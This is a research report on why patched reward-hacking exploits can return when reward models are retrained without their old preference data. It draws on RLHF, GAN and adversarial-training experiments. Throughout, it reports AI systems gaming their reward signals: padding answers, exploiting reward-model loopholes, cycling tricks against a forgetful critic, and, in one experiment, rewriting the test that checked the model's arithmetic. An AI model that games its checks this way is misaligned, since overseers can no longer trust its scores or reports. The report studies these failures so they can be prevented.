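Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed this kind of table for any model that learns tasks in sequence. They also summarise it in one number, backward transfer, which measures how later training has changed performance on earlier tasks. If R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, and there are T tasks, then

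backward transfer = [sum of R(T, i) − R(i, i) for i = 1 to T − 1] / (T − 1)

In the example, backward transfer is [(34 − 96) + (90 − 95)] / 2 = −33.5 percentage points. A negative value means the model has forgotten. The accuracies in *RL Forgets!* give −17.7 points for GSPO and −28.1 for supervised fine-tuning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found that an ordinary network's backward transfer on rotated digit images worsened from −8 to −40 points when they trained it on each task for five passes instead of one. A warm-started reward model might likewise lose more of an old patch if developers train it longer on the new pairs.

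The average can hide what happened to each exploit. Almost all of the −33.5 comes from padding, and with only 100 pairs, the five-point fall for flattery could be chance. Backward transfer also misses a penalty that disappears and comes back. If round 3 had patched padding again and returned its accuracy to 96%, padding would contribute zero to the sum, even though the round 2 reward model had already lost much of the penalty. Reading down each column avoids this problem. Recording the average difference in score also helps, because a concise answer that wins by 0.1 points counts the same towards accuracy as one that wins by 2, but the smaller lead is much easier to lose.

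### Telling the causes apart

The fixed pairs cover the kinds of padding that the developers already know about. To diagnose a return, they also need new pairs that match the policy's latest padded answers with better ones. Together the two sets separate three causes:

| Accuracy on old pairs | Accuracy on new pairs | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was high, now low | Low | The reward model lost the penalty | Put the old examples back and retrain |
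| Still high | Low | The policy found a variant that the patch never covered | Label examples of the variant |
| Still high | High | The policy has kept the habit despite the penalty | Change how the policy trains |

Developers can check for a lost penalty by scoring the new pairs with both last round's reward model and the new one. If the old model ranks the padded answers below the better ones and the new model ranks them above, the latest retraining removed the penalty. This check requires no further training of the policy.

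A new variant can look like the return of an old exploit, especially if developers track only a broad category such as "padding". For example, a patch against long closing summaries may not cover answers that restate the question at length. In other branches of their experiment, Beigi and colleagues corrected two of the three weaknesses in the faulty reward and left one open. After 60 more steps, 49% to 61% of answers exploited the remaining weakness, depending on which one it was, and these answers made up 85% to 91% of all exploits. Liu and colleagues found that patches written by language models often blocked a loophole's shallow form but left the underlying mechanism intact. Restoring old preference data would not help in such cases, because the old penalty is still working.

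A persistent habit is harder to recognise because the reward model is working correctly. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first trained models to follow misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, then used GRPO to reward the correct option and penalise the hinted one. They measured how often a hint turned a correct answer into the suggested wrong one. This rate fell from 70.3% to 6.6% in GPT-OSS-20B, but in the smaller Qwen3-4B it was 71.9% before GRPO and 74.8% after. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions without hints also fell, from 46.8% to 25.1%.

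GRPO's formula suggests one reason such training can fail. If every answer in a group uses the exploit and gets the same score, none differs from the average and the policy learns nothing from that group. With four answers per prompt, as in this experiment, a policy that exploits 95% of the time will produce such a group for 81% of prompts. Supervised training on correct answers can give GRPO something to reinforce. When He and colleagues ran one pass of it before GRPO, the Qwen model's rate fell to 1.3%.

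Developers can expect some padding early in a round, since the exploit rate in Beigi and colleagues' experiment took 20 steps to fall from 40% to 6% under the gold reward. If the original policy padded, a strong KL penalty can also keep padding at a low level indefinitely. Developers have better grounds to suspect a persistent habit when the rate stops falling while still well above that level and accuracy on both sets of pairs stays high.

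## What experiments with repeated reward-model retraining show

The most direct evidence on keeping old preference data comes from Wolf and colleagues, who ran four rounds of RLHF under each of the three data rules. Keeping all the data gave the best overall quality, but they did not track any particular exploit, so the experiment supports keeping old data without showing that exploits return when developers discard it. Other experiments that retrain a reward model, or test one on a new policy, provide partial evidence.

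### Four rounds under three data rules

In these experiments, a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human annotators. Its scores were the gold reward, which the policy never received. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 million in the main experiments and 160 million in some others.

In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model, rather than updating the previous one, and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they used both the reward model and the gold model to score the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions. Overoptimisation appears as a widening gap between the two scores.

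In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this, since it subtracted only 0.02 points at 200 nats.

By the fourth round, all three data rules had prevented the collapse, provided the policy restarted each round. Gold scores stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Accumulating data did best, with its clearest lead between 50 and 200 nats, and sampling did slightly better than replacing. The rules already ranked in this order in round 2.

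| Data rule | Training pairs in round 4 | Pairs from rounds 1 to 3 | Weight updates in round 4 | Random seeds | Gold score in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1,000 | 0 | about 160 | 4 | Well above round 1 |
| Sample | 1,000 | about 750 | about 160 | 8 | Slightly above replace |
| Accumulate | 4,000 | 3,000 | about 625 | 8 | Highest |

The numbers of updates follow from training for five passes through the data in batches of 32. Improvement slowed after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained under every rule.

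### Why accumulating did best

By round 4, the accumulating reward model had received four times as much data and four times as many updates as the other two. Either difference could explain why it performed better, even if no old exploit returned under the other rules. Wolf and colleagues connect the result to an earlier finding that larger training sets reduce overoptimisation.

Sampling gives a fairer comparison with replacing because both used 1,000 pairs. In round 4, sampling used about 750 old pairs in place of new ones and still did slightly better. The old pairs were therefore at least as useful as the new ones they displaced, but the difference was small and the replace rule had only four seeds. A condition with 4,000 new pairs, all from the latest policy, would have separated the effect of keeping old data from the effect of having more data.

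Whether the benefit of old data comes from its age or its quantity matters less to a developer who has already paid for the old labels. Accumulating lets the developer train on four rounds of labels while paying only for one new round and some extra computing, so the advice to keep old data holds in either case.

The replace rule also did better than the three-weight example would predict. Its fourth round nearly repeated its first, with a fresh reward model, a restarted policy and 1,000 pairs. The main difference was that the pairs came from the round 3 policy instead of the original one. If the new reward model had repeated all the round 1 errors, the restarted policy could have exploited them again, and its gold score should have collapsed as before. The score did not collapse, which is evidence against the strictest form of the alternation, in which each fresh reward model has only the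 latest patch.

Old exploits could still have returned without changing the average gold score, if they replaced others that were equally harmful. The round 3 policy may also have used the old exploits often enough for the new labels to penalise them again, which would have maintained the patch without old data. The gold model may share some of the smaller models' errors. If it also overvalues long answers, padding raises the gold score and the experiment cannot count it as an exploit.

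Another of Wolf and colleagues' measures would probably miss a lost penalty too. They compared the distribution of each reward model's scores with that of the gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. In the final round, the two stayed close under the replace rule. However, the comparison uses only the current policy's answers, so it has the same weakness as an accuracy test on recent pairs.

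Wolf and colleagues also considered whether repeated retraining would eventually stop changing the reward model. They call a reward model stable if optimising a policy against it, collecting new preferences and retraining would give the same reward model. An existing theorem guarantees steady convergence to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, since a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy. More rounds of retraining are therefore not guaranteed to end the problem.

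### Keeping old reward models and old policies

Developers can also keep the old reward models and combine them with the new one. Suppose the round 1 reward model gives padding a score of −1, the next two give it +1, and all three use the same scale. Averaging the scores gives +0.33, which still rewards padding, while taking the lowest score gives −1, which keeps the full original penalty. Wolf and colleagues tried both methods and also averaged the models' weights.

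With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the saved models' scores or weights did not clearly improve on using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score worked much better, and by round 4 the results were close to those from accumulating preference data. Old reward models may therefore preserve some of the information in the old data. Using them takes more computation because every saved model has to score every answer during training, unless developers merge the weights into a single model.

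Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable option. A continued policy, trained with sampled data, overoptimised again in round 2 and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4. Restarted policies improved every round under the same data rule. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to falling entropy, which left the continued policy's answers too uniform for reinforcement learning to find better ones.

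They also tried a compromise that starts each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final policies. Results improved steadily across rounds, particularly with the larger reward model, but did not match those from restarting. The method also could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most.

Lost penalties may not have caused these failures, because a policy carried over from an earlier round can keep a bad habit that the new reward model scores correctly. The policy's gold score does not show which of the two causes is responsible, so an experiment on returning exploits also needs fixed test pairs like those described earlier.

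### Testing a reward model on a new policy

A reward model can look reliable during training because the policy trained alongside it no longer produces the answers that the reward model would misjudge. Researchers can test for this by freezing the reward model and training a new policy on its scores. Like a restarted policy, the new policy explores from the beginning and may find reward-model errors that the first policy avoided.

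*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version of this test. The researchers trained agents on nine video games using a reward model learned from up to 6,800 labels, most of them simulated from the true game score. The reward model kept learning as the agent played, and its training data included every pair labelled so far. The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

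The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained alongside a changing reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. Its predicted reward rose dramatically while its true score fell, because it had found loopholes in the reward model that remained even though all the old labels had been kept.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. During normal training, the true score sometimes dipped temporarily while the predicted reward rose. They argue that when the reward model keeps learning, annotators can mark down an exploit as soon as it becomes common. This protection ends when labelling stops, even if the data remain. The test does not show whether the new agents found loopholes that earlier labels had closed or ones that no agent had used before.

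McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied what makes a reward model fail this test. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward efficiently. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, collected in 50 batches while an agent trained alongside it. They varied how long this agent trained between batches, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For every total, they trained ten reward models and tested each on five new agents.

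More training helped the original agent but harmed the new ones. McKinney and colleagues suggest that this was due to the comparisons used to train the reward model. With 8 million steps, the original agent soon ran well, so most of the behaviour it supplied for labelling was good. The comparisons covered bad, mediocre and good running more evenly with 1 million steps. A new agent starts out running badly, and a reward model trained on little bad running guides it poorly.

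For example, 50 batches of 40 comparisons make up the full 2,000. If the agent runs badly for the first 20 batches, 800 comparisons show bad running. If it learns to run well after three batches, only 120 do. The reward model keeps all its data in both cases, but in the second it has far fewer examples of the behaviour a new agent will start with.

After a successful patch, new comparisons likewise contain few padded answers, and the replace rule then removes the old ones. A policy restarted at that point resembles McKinney and colleagues' new agent, because it may produce behaviour that is rare or absent in the reward model's labelled data.

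The new agents' poor running does not show that they had rediscovered an exploit. Longer training also changed more than the mixture of comparisons, so the researchers offer their explanation as a hypothesis. When they repeated the test in a small grid world, more training did not harm the new agents. They suggest that this task may have been too simple to show a gradual decline, since agents tended either to find the best policy or to fail completely.

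A different grid world gives clearer evidence that missing data can mislead a new agent. It had two rooms, and agents earned reward for staying in one of them. The original agents rarely visited the other room, so the comparisons contained little information about it, and some reward models wrongly gave parts of it high scores. Many new agents went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models reduced these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original one. The original agents performed about equally well with one reward model or five, so their results did not reveal the problem.

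### A repair that held until training continued

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with hand-written rewards that have known flaws and uses preferences to learn corrections. In the traffic control task, the reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the policy learned to block a motorway entrance with the cars it controlled so that slower traffic could not join. The other tasks were managing a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and watering tomatoes in a simple grid world.

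In each round, the researchers compared the latest policy's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy and fitted the correction to all the preferences collected so far. The final rewards reliably trained new policies from different random seeds. When the researchers trained with the repaired reward for longer, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but it deteriorated in the diabetes task once training went well beyond the length used during the repair.

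Good behavior from a new policy is therefore reassuring only for the amount of training that was tested. If developers intend to train the next policy for 6,000 steps, a test that stops after 1,000 could miss an exploit that takes longer to develop.

The repair succeeded partly because it kept all the preferences and partly because it added two terms to the usual preference loss. One discourages changes where the original reward already ranks a pair correctly. The other encourages the correction to lower the worse behaviour's score instead of raising the better one's. Without these terms, the method kept the same kind of data but gave worse and less stable results in all four tasks. It began to overvalue poor actions by the reference policy because those actions appeared on the winning side of comparisons. A patch can therefore create a new error while correcting an old one, even when no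 data are lost.

Some of the competing methods also alternated between good and bad performance as they collected more preferences. The researchers attribute this to small changes in the reward that caused large changes in the policy. So a policy that gets worse, recovers and gets worse again is not, by itself, evidence that discarding data has brought back an old exploit.

### Updating on current data alone

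Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) provide the best counter-evidence in *Cooper*. They updated a reward model on current data alone and found no sign of it getting worse. They trained small language models on mathematics problems. After each batch, they updated the policy and then continued training the reward model from its latest weights, using only pairs from that batch. In this report's terms, this is the replace rule with a warm start and a very short round.

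Training with a fixed reward model lowered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 38.5% to 24.8%. Training with the updated reward model instead raised it to 42.7%, slightly above the 42.2% reached with a program that checks answers by fixed rules. The results for a Qwen model fell in the same order. The fixed reward model's scores for Qwen jumped to nearly the maximum after about 120 steps while accuracy on a test set dropped, a clear sign of exploitation. The updated reward model's scores stayed around the middle of the range.

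The reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark also stayed close to 89.7%, varying by less than half a percentage point. Hong and colleagues conclude that frequent updates close loopholes before the policy can fully exploit them. If so, the length of a round matters as much as the data rule, because the policy has far more time to exploit a missing penalty in a round of 6,000 steps than in a single step.

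However, Cooper's new data keep training the reward model to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones, as the old data did. The better answer in each pair is one of the policy's own answers that the rule-based program marked correct. The worse answer is a version of it that a helper model has altered to reach a wrong result, and the program checks that the result is wrong. The training set has 10,000 questions and each batch uses 512, so the same questions repeat about every 20 steps, for ten passes in total.

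An exploit returns only when new data stop including comparisons in which it loses. Cooper never tests a change like this, such as training on a batch about padding and then on batches about flattery. Its pairs are also not patches in the usual sense, because the wrong answers come from the helper model rather than from the policy's own exploits. The benchmark measures whether the reward model can judge ordinary mathematical answers, so the score could stay at 89.7% even if the reward model stopped penalizing one rare exploit.

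Cooper shows that a warm-started reward model can train only on current data for nearly 200 steps without losing its general accuracy, so discarding old data does not always cause forgetting. This finding applies most clearly to tasks where a program can check answers and every new batch covers the same basic distinction.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes SAVE, a method that also updates the reward model during policy training. At each step, SAVE trains the reward model on groups of answers from the current policy, using the reward model's own scores to help decide which answers count as good or bad examples. This could make a lost penalty harder to restore. If the reward model begins to score padding highly, padded answers may be selected as good examples, and training on them would reinforce the error.

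### Following one exploit across rounds

A partial search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that follows one named exploit through several rounds of retraining, with and without the old data. The closest work is by Baldo and colleagues, whose Dynalize method drops a penalty once no sampled answer triggers it.

In a creative-writing experiment, the method added a penalty at step 25 for "excessive length inflation", which covered stories of well over 2,000 words with unnecessary scenes and epilogues. It later removed the penalty, then added one with the same name at step 45. Overlong stories had apparently disappeared and come back within 20 steps.

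We would expect this pattern if a penalty disappeared because it had worked and its absence let the exploit return. But this is only one case, and no parallel run kept the penalty in place. The second version's description was different, setting the length at more than 2,500 words and focusing on repeated endings, so the two penalties may not have covered quite the same behaviour. The reward model never changed during the run, so the case provides no evidence about how retraining affects a learned penalty.

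The same study also shows that an exploit can persist even when developers keep all the data. After Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model with added preference pairs targeting 20 known exploit patterns, the policy mostly exploited new ones. But the 15 patterns found in the second run again included "stacked multi-part questions", replies that ask the patient two or more things at once. The added pairs covered all the earlier patterns as a group, and some patterns may have had too few examples. Any comparison of rules for keeping or discarding old data therefore has to confirm first that the patch worked.

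Marta and colleagues continued training a reward model on new preferences alone, but they tracked skills rather than exploits. In one task, a robot had already learned to close a drawer. After the researchers fine-tuned its reward model on a small set of new preferences, the model gave high scores to only a narrow range of situations, and the new policy learned to avoid the left side of the drawer. This shows that a few new preferences can distort a reward model's scores well beyond the situations those preferences cover. It leaves open whether the damage would extend to an old penalty for an exploit, and whether a language model would then find the exploit again.

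In the missing experiment, researchers would patch one named exploit, confirm that the patch works, and then retrain the reward model for several rounds on other topics. They would compare training sets of equal size that either keep the old patch pairs or replace them with new ones. After each round, they would test the reward model on a fixed set of pairs that target the exploit and measure how often restarted and continued policies produce it.

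This experiment would be feasible at the scale of Wolf and colleagues' study. Four rounds took them about 35 hours per seed on a single A100 graphics processor, plus 18 hours to score the results with the gold model. Two data rules, two kinds of starting policy and eight seeds would make 32 runs, or about 1,700 processor-hours. Eight A100s could finish them in about nine days.

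## Image and text generators that revive errors their judge has forgotten

A generative adversarial network (GAN) can repeat the cycle of exploit and patch thousands of times in one training run. One of its two neural networks, the generator, turns random numbers into images, and the other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to better separate real images from the generator's latest ones and updating the generator to produce images that the discriminator scores as more likely to be real.

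In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator corresponds to the policy, the discriminator to the reward model, and the images labelled real or generated to the preference data. An artifact, meaning a visible flaw that the discriminator overlooks, corresponds to an exploit. An ordinary GAN follows the replace rule, since each discriminator step uses only the latest generated images. Both networks continue from their previous weights, so GANs provide much more evidence about warm-started reward models and continued policies than about fresh starts and policy restarts.

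### A buffer of old images

Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, used a GAN to make computer-drawn pictures of eyes look like photographs. They wanted to use the pictures to train a second network to estimate where a person is looking, since the direction of gaze in a drawn eye is already known. They warned that training the discriminator only on the latest images could result in the generator "re-introducing the artifacts that the discriminator has forgotten about". They reasoned that the discriminator should be able to reject every image the generator has ever produced, because all of them are fake.

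One remedy is to keep a fixed-size buffer of earlier generated images. Half of the generated images in each discriminator batch come from the current generator and half from the buffer. After each step, half a batch of new images replaces randomly chosen old ones in the buffer.

The gaze estimator's average error on real photographs was 7.8 degrees with the buffer and 12.2 degrees without it. Training on the original drawings gave an error of 11.2 degrees, so the GAN made the estimator worse when it had no buffer. The images it produced without the buffer had obvious artifacts around the corners of the eyes. However, Shrivastava and colleagues compared finished images and did not track whether artifacts disappeared and came back during training. They also expected a lack of memory to make training diverge, which could have caused the same artifacts.

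Images don't stay in a buffer like this for long. Suppose it holds 5,000 images and each step replaces 50 of them at random. Half of the images in the buffer at any moment are gone after 69 steps, and only about one in 23,000 remains after 1,000 steps. The buffer can stop an artifact from returning soon after it disappears, but it offers little direct protection against much older ones.

### Testing discriminators on old images

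Two groups tested for forgetting more directly in 2018. In *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, Liang, Li and colleagues trained a GAN on handwritten digits and saved 70,000 generated images at regular intervals. They trained a new discriminator on one set at a time, without the earlier sets. Each time it moved on to the next set, it became much worse at recognising the previous set as fake. This was a harsher test than ordinary GAN training, because they trained the discriminator to convergence on every set.

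In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) had the discriminator score the same set of generated digits throughout a normal training run. Developers can similarly score fixed test pairs with each new reward model. The discriminator's scores for the same fake image varied so much between iterations 10,000 and 200,000 that they looked random. In a simpler task, where the real data formed eight clusters in a circle, the discriminator at iteration 3,500 classified fakes from iteration 3,000 as real. The generator kept moving around the circle and never settled.

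Liang and colleagues saw the same circling and reduced it with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the discriminator weights that mattered for earlier fakes. This helps the discriminator retain what it learned without storing any images. On the eight clusters, the method raised a standard score for quality and variety from 2.8 to as much as 7.7, where real data would score about 7.9. The gains on photographs were smaller, particularly for GANs that already used other stabilising techniques. The penalty also slows the discriminator's learning, which can stabilise a GAN by itself, so the improvement may not come entirely from better retention.

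### How one old example can stop the oscillation

Thanh-Tung and Tran also analysed a GAN small enough to work through by hand, known as the Dirac GAN. Its only real example is the number 0, and the generator's only output is a number θ. The discriminator scores any number x as

D(x) = ψx

where the slope ψ is its only weight. It changes ψ to increase the real point's lead, D(0) − D(θ), while the generator moves θ to increase D(θ). With a step size of η, each iteration makes two updates:

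ψ ← ψ − ηθ

θ ← θ + ηψ

Suppose θ starts at 0.8, ψ starts at 0 and η is 0.5. The real point always scores 0, so any fake point with a positive score beats it.

| Iteration | Slope ψ | Current fake point θ | Score of the old fake point at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.70 | 0.25 | −0.56 |
| 3 | −0.83 | −0.16 | −0.66 |
| 6 | −0.09 | −0.82 | −0.07 |
| 9 | +0.82 | +0.07 | +0.65 |
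| 12 | +0.18 | +0.83 | +0.14 |

At first the fake point is to the right of zero, so the discriminator's slope becomes negative and pushes the point left. The slope is close to its steepest when the fake point reaches zero, and the point overshoots. The discriminator now trains on fake points to the left of zero, and its slope gradually turns positive. By iteration 9 it gives the fake point's original position, 0.8, a much higher score than the real point. The generator moves the fake point right again, and after 12 iterations the point is almost back where it started.

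Answer length could behave the same way. A reward model trained only to reject padding may learn that shorter is always better. Once the policy's answers become too short, a new reward model trained only to reject those may learn that longer is always better, and padding returns.

Keeping an old example cannot help a discriminator that can only draw a straight line, because a line cannot slope down on both sides of zero. Thanh-Tung and Tran therefore gave the discriminator a hidden layer with two units, which is enough to form a peak at zero. But the extra capacity did not stop the oscillation. With the fake point at 0.8, compare two functions that such a network can represent:

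- D(x) = −|x| has a peak at zero and puts the real point ahead by 0.8.
- D(x) = −2 × max(x, 0) slopes down only on the right and puts the real point ahead by 1.6.

Training on the current fake point alone favours the one-sided function because that function gives the larger lead. But it scores every point to the left of zero as highly as the real point. Thanh-Tung and Tran proved that, with a single fake point, the discriminator with the largest lead never has a peak at zero.

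They then trained the discriminator on two fake points, an old one to the left of zero and the current one to the right. By the tenth iteration its scores peaked at zero. A peak there pushes the fake point towards zero from either side, so the generator is not pushed back to its old position. Small fluctuations remained, which the researchers attribute to a large, constant step size.

The old point helps because it is on the opposite side of zero from the current one. If both had been on the same side, the one-sided function would still have given the largest lead. A stored example is therefore useful only if it rules out an error that the current examples allow and the judge has enough capacity to fit it along with them.

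The example has a single dimension, so one point can represent all the errors on one side. Thanh-Tung and Tran consider storing old images inefficient in practice because the number of samples needed to describe a distribution grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They prefer methods that make the discriminator's score peak at every real example, which gives the discriminator a rule that remains useful as the fakes change.

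### Text generators and language models

Text discriminators also become worse at recognising older output, though the one measurement available shows a small loss. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *ColdGANs*, trained discriminators to distinguish human summaries of news articles from a language model's. One discriminator trained on ordinary samples, in which the model draws each word at random according to its probabilities. Another trained on greedy samples, in which the model always picks the most probable word. Both were then tested on text from the current model and from a copy saved one epoch (one pass through the training data) earlier. The table gives the average probability that each discriminator assigned to a text being human:

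| Text | Discriminator trained on ordinary samples | Discriminator trained on greedy samples |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary, current | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary, one epoch earlier | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Greedy, current | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Greedy, one epoch earlier | 0.75 | 0.26 |

Each discriminator gave text from one epoch earlier a slightly higher probability of being human than current text of the kind it had trained on (0.31 versus 0.23, and 0.26 versus 0.17). Current text scored 0.56 and 0.62 below human text, so a generator that returned to its earlier style would close only about a seventh of the gap. The discriminators also appear to have trained only on the current model's text, in which case they had never learned to recognise the older text and could not have forgotten it.

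The sampling method mattered far more than the age of the text. The discriminator trained on ordinary samples gave current greedy text a score of 0.76, almost the same as human text. The worst errors were on a kind of text missing from the training data.

Scialom and colleagues nevertheless added a buffer and replaced 1% of the discriminator's training examples with recent old ones. They chose 1% because that had been enough to prevent catastrophic forgetting in earlier research on lifelong learning. They also trained without the buffer and found that it had very little effect on the quality of the generated text. On question writing, one measure of overlap with human questions fell from 48.93 to 48.50 with the buffer, while another rose from 20.52 to 20.55. All three measures for summaries improved, by 0.14 to 0.20 points. This comparison does not show whether the buffer improved the discriminator's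 scores on old text.

A buffer made a much bigger difference in a more recent experiment that is also closer to RLHF. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a language model to answer questions using only examples of expert answers. The same model also acted as a critic, which was shown an expert's answer and one of the policy's and had to pick the expert's or declare a tie. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward when the critic picked the wrong answer and a smaller reward for a tie. Half of the critic's comparisons used the policy's latest answers, and half used answers from a buffer of all the policy's past answers.

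Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps. The critic eventually rated every comparison a tie, and the policy stopped improving. Cai and colleagues report that the policy had learned to cycle through a fixed set of tricks that exploited the critic's forgetting. This is the closest parallel in this literature to a patched exploit that returns, because it involves a language model, pairwise comparisons and reinforcement learning. But the published evidence is mainly the swings in reward, and it doesn't include a count of how often each trick appeared. The policy and the critic also share their weights, so training the policy could itself have disrupted the critic. Even with the buffer, rewards still oscillated when the model learned to write poetry.

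Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, call discriminator forgetting a common failure and guard against it with two buffers. One holds the most recent answers, and the other keeps a roughly uniform random sample of all answers so far that passed an automatic check. Each supplies half of the generated examples. The second buffer retains older answers that a constantly overwritten buffer would lose, although each period's share of it shrinks over time, as under the sample rule.

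In one task, a model could earn reward by rewriting the test that checked its arithmetic. This cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell back to almost zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as machine-written. They do not separate the effect of the buffers from that of the discriminator itself, so the result does not show that old examples kept the cheating from coming back.

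### Where the comparison with reward models fails

A discriminator's correct score for an output depends on what the generator currently produces. If people and the generator supply equal numbers of examples, the best possible score for a feature is

share of human examples with the feature / (share of human examples + share of generated examples)

In Damani and colleagues' story-writing experiment, about 10% of human stories had an ominous tone, compared with more than half of those from a model trained without a discriminator. If we take the second figure as 50%, a discriminator that judged stories by tone alone should give an ominous story a 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, probability of being human. If the generator then made only 10% of its stories ominous, the correct probability would rise to 0.5. Some of what looks like forgetting in a discriminator is therefore a correct response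 to a change in the generator.

Old examples can even mislead the discriminator. If half of the generated stories came from a buffer in which 50% were ominous, the combined share would be 30% and the score would stay at 0.25. The discriminator would keep penalising an ominous tone even though the generator now used it only as often as people do. Human preferences are meant to be more stable. A padded answer is still worse than a concise one after the policy has stopped padding, so the old label remains correct. The case for keeping old data is therefore stronger for reward models than for discriminators, as long as people's preferences have not changed.

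The two judges also differ in what they must remember once training succeeds. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (Chen, Zhai and Houlsby, 2018) points out that the best discriminator against a perfect generator gives every image a score of 0.5 and doesn't need to remember anything. A reward model must still be able to rank a padded answer below a concise one, because the next policy may pad its answers. Researchers who want to reuse a discriminator after training face a similar problem. *Re-using Adversarial Mask Discriminators for Test-time Training under Distribution Shifts* (2021) describes a discriminator that judges outlines of objects in images and is trained on deliberately corrupted outlines until the end, so that it does not forget what bad ones look like.

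GANs and reward models also get their labels differently. Every generated image is fake by definition, so GAN training can label new examples for free at every step, and the discriminator can soon penalise an artifact that has returned. Preference labels usually cost money and arrive once per round, so restoring a lost penalty without the old data takes longer and means paying annotators again.

Even without a buffer, a GAN's discriminator normally trains on real images from the same fixed collection in every batch. The replace rule keeps no fixed data, so a warm-started reward model could forget more than a discriminator does.

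## Classifiers that lose robustness to earlier attacks

GAN experiments rarely track one flaw from round to round, but research on adversarial attacks routinely does. An adversarial attack is a procedure that alters an input slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. For example, it may change a photograph of a cat in ways people barely notice so that the classifier labels it a dog. The procedure is a program, so researchers can run it on every new version of a classifier to see whether an old attack works again.

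The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step the attack alters a batch of training images to raise the current classifier's error as far as it can, and the classifier then learns to give the altered images their correct labels. Training looks for the weights w that minimise the average, over all training images, of

max over δ in S of loss(f_w(x + δ), y)

where x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the alteration and S is the set of alterations that the attack allows. The classifier corresponds to the reward model, the attack to an exploit, and the altered images with their correct labels to a patch. Researchers have also tried adversarial training on reward models themselves.

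A classifier trained against one set of alterations often remains weak against others. When a new attack appears, developers have to train on it and decide whether to keep training on the old ones.

### Four attacks in sequence

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied this decision on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their classifier met four attacks in this order:

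- l2 changes pixel values and limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of squares).
- Spatial distortion shifts parts of the image slightly.
- l-infinity changes pixel values and limits the largest change to any single value.
- Recolouring shifts the image's colours.

They trained the classifier against l2 for 100 passes through the data, then fine-tuned it for ten passes each time a new attack arrived. They call this process continual robust training. In its simplest version, each update uses only the newest attack, which is the replace rule with a warm start. The table gives the percentage of test images that the classifier labelled correctly:

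| Latest training | Unaltered images | l2 | Spatial distortion | l-infinity | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 91.17 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 |
| Spatial distortion | 80.89 | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 |
| l-infinity | 87.99 | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 |
| Recolouring | 90.41 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 |

Accuracy under spatial distortion rose to 54.5% when the classifier trained on it, fell to 11.17% after the next update and ended at 3.93%, almost as low as before that training. The warm start preserved very little robustness. In a separate experiment, a classifier trained from scratch against l-infinity alone scored 6.34% under spatial distortion, only about five points below the warm-started classifier's 11.17%.

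Meanwhile, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 80.89% to 90.41%. Developers who watched only that figure would have thought the last two updates had improved the classifier.

When Dai and colleagues ran every known attack on each image and trained on the most damaging result, accuracy under spatial distortion stayed at 57.53%. Worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks, was 36.02% after the last update, compared with 2.49% for the classifier trained only on the newest attack. But running every attack on every image takes longer as attacks accumulate. The three updates took 4.0, 5.6 and 8.5 hours, compared with 2.8, 1.6 and 3.1 hours for the newest attack alone.

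A faster method, adapted from earlier work by Croce and Hein, picks one known attack for each batch. The chance of picking an attack is the classifier's recent error rate on it divided by the sum of the error rates for all known attacks. The classifier therefore trains more often on an old attack when its defence against that attack starts to weaken. If training errors matched the final test errors, l-infinity would get about 35% of batches and l2 about 17%. Each update took about 2.3 hours regardless of the number of attacks, and the classifier ended with 44.81% accuracy under spatial distortion and a worst-case accuracy of 29.44%.

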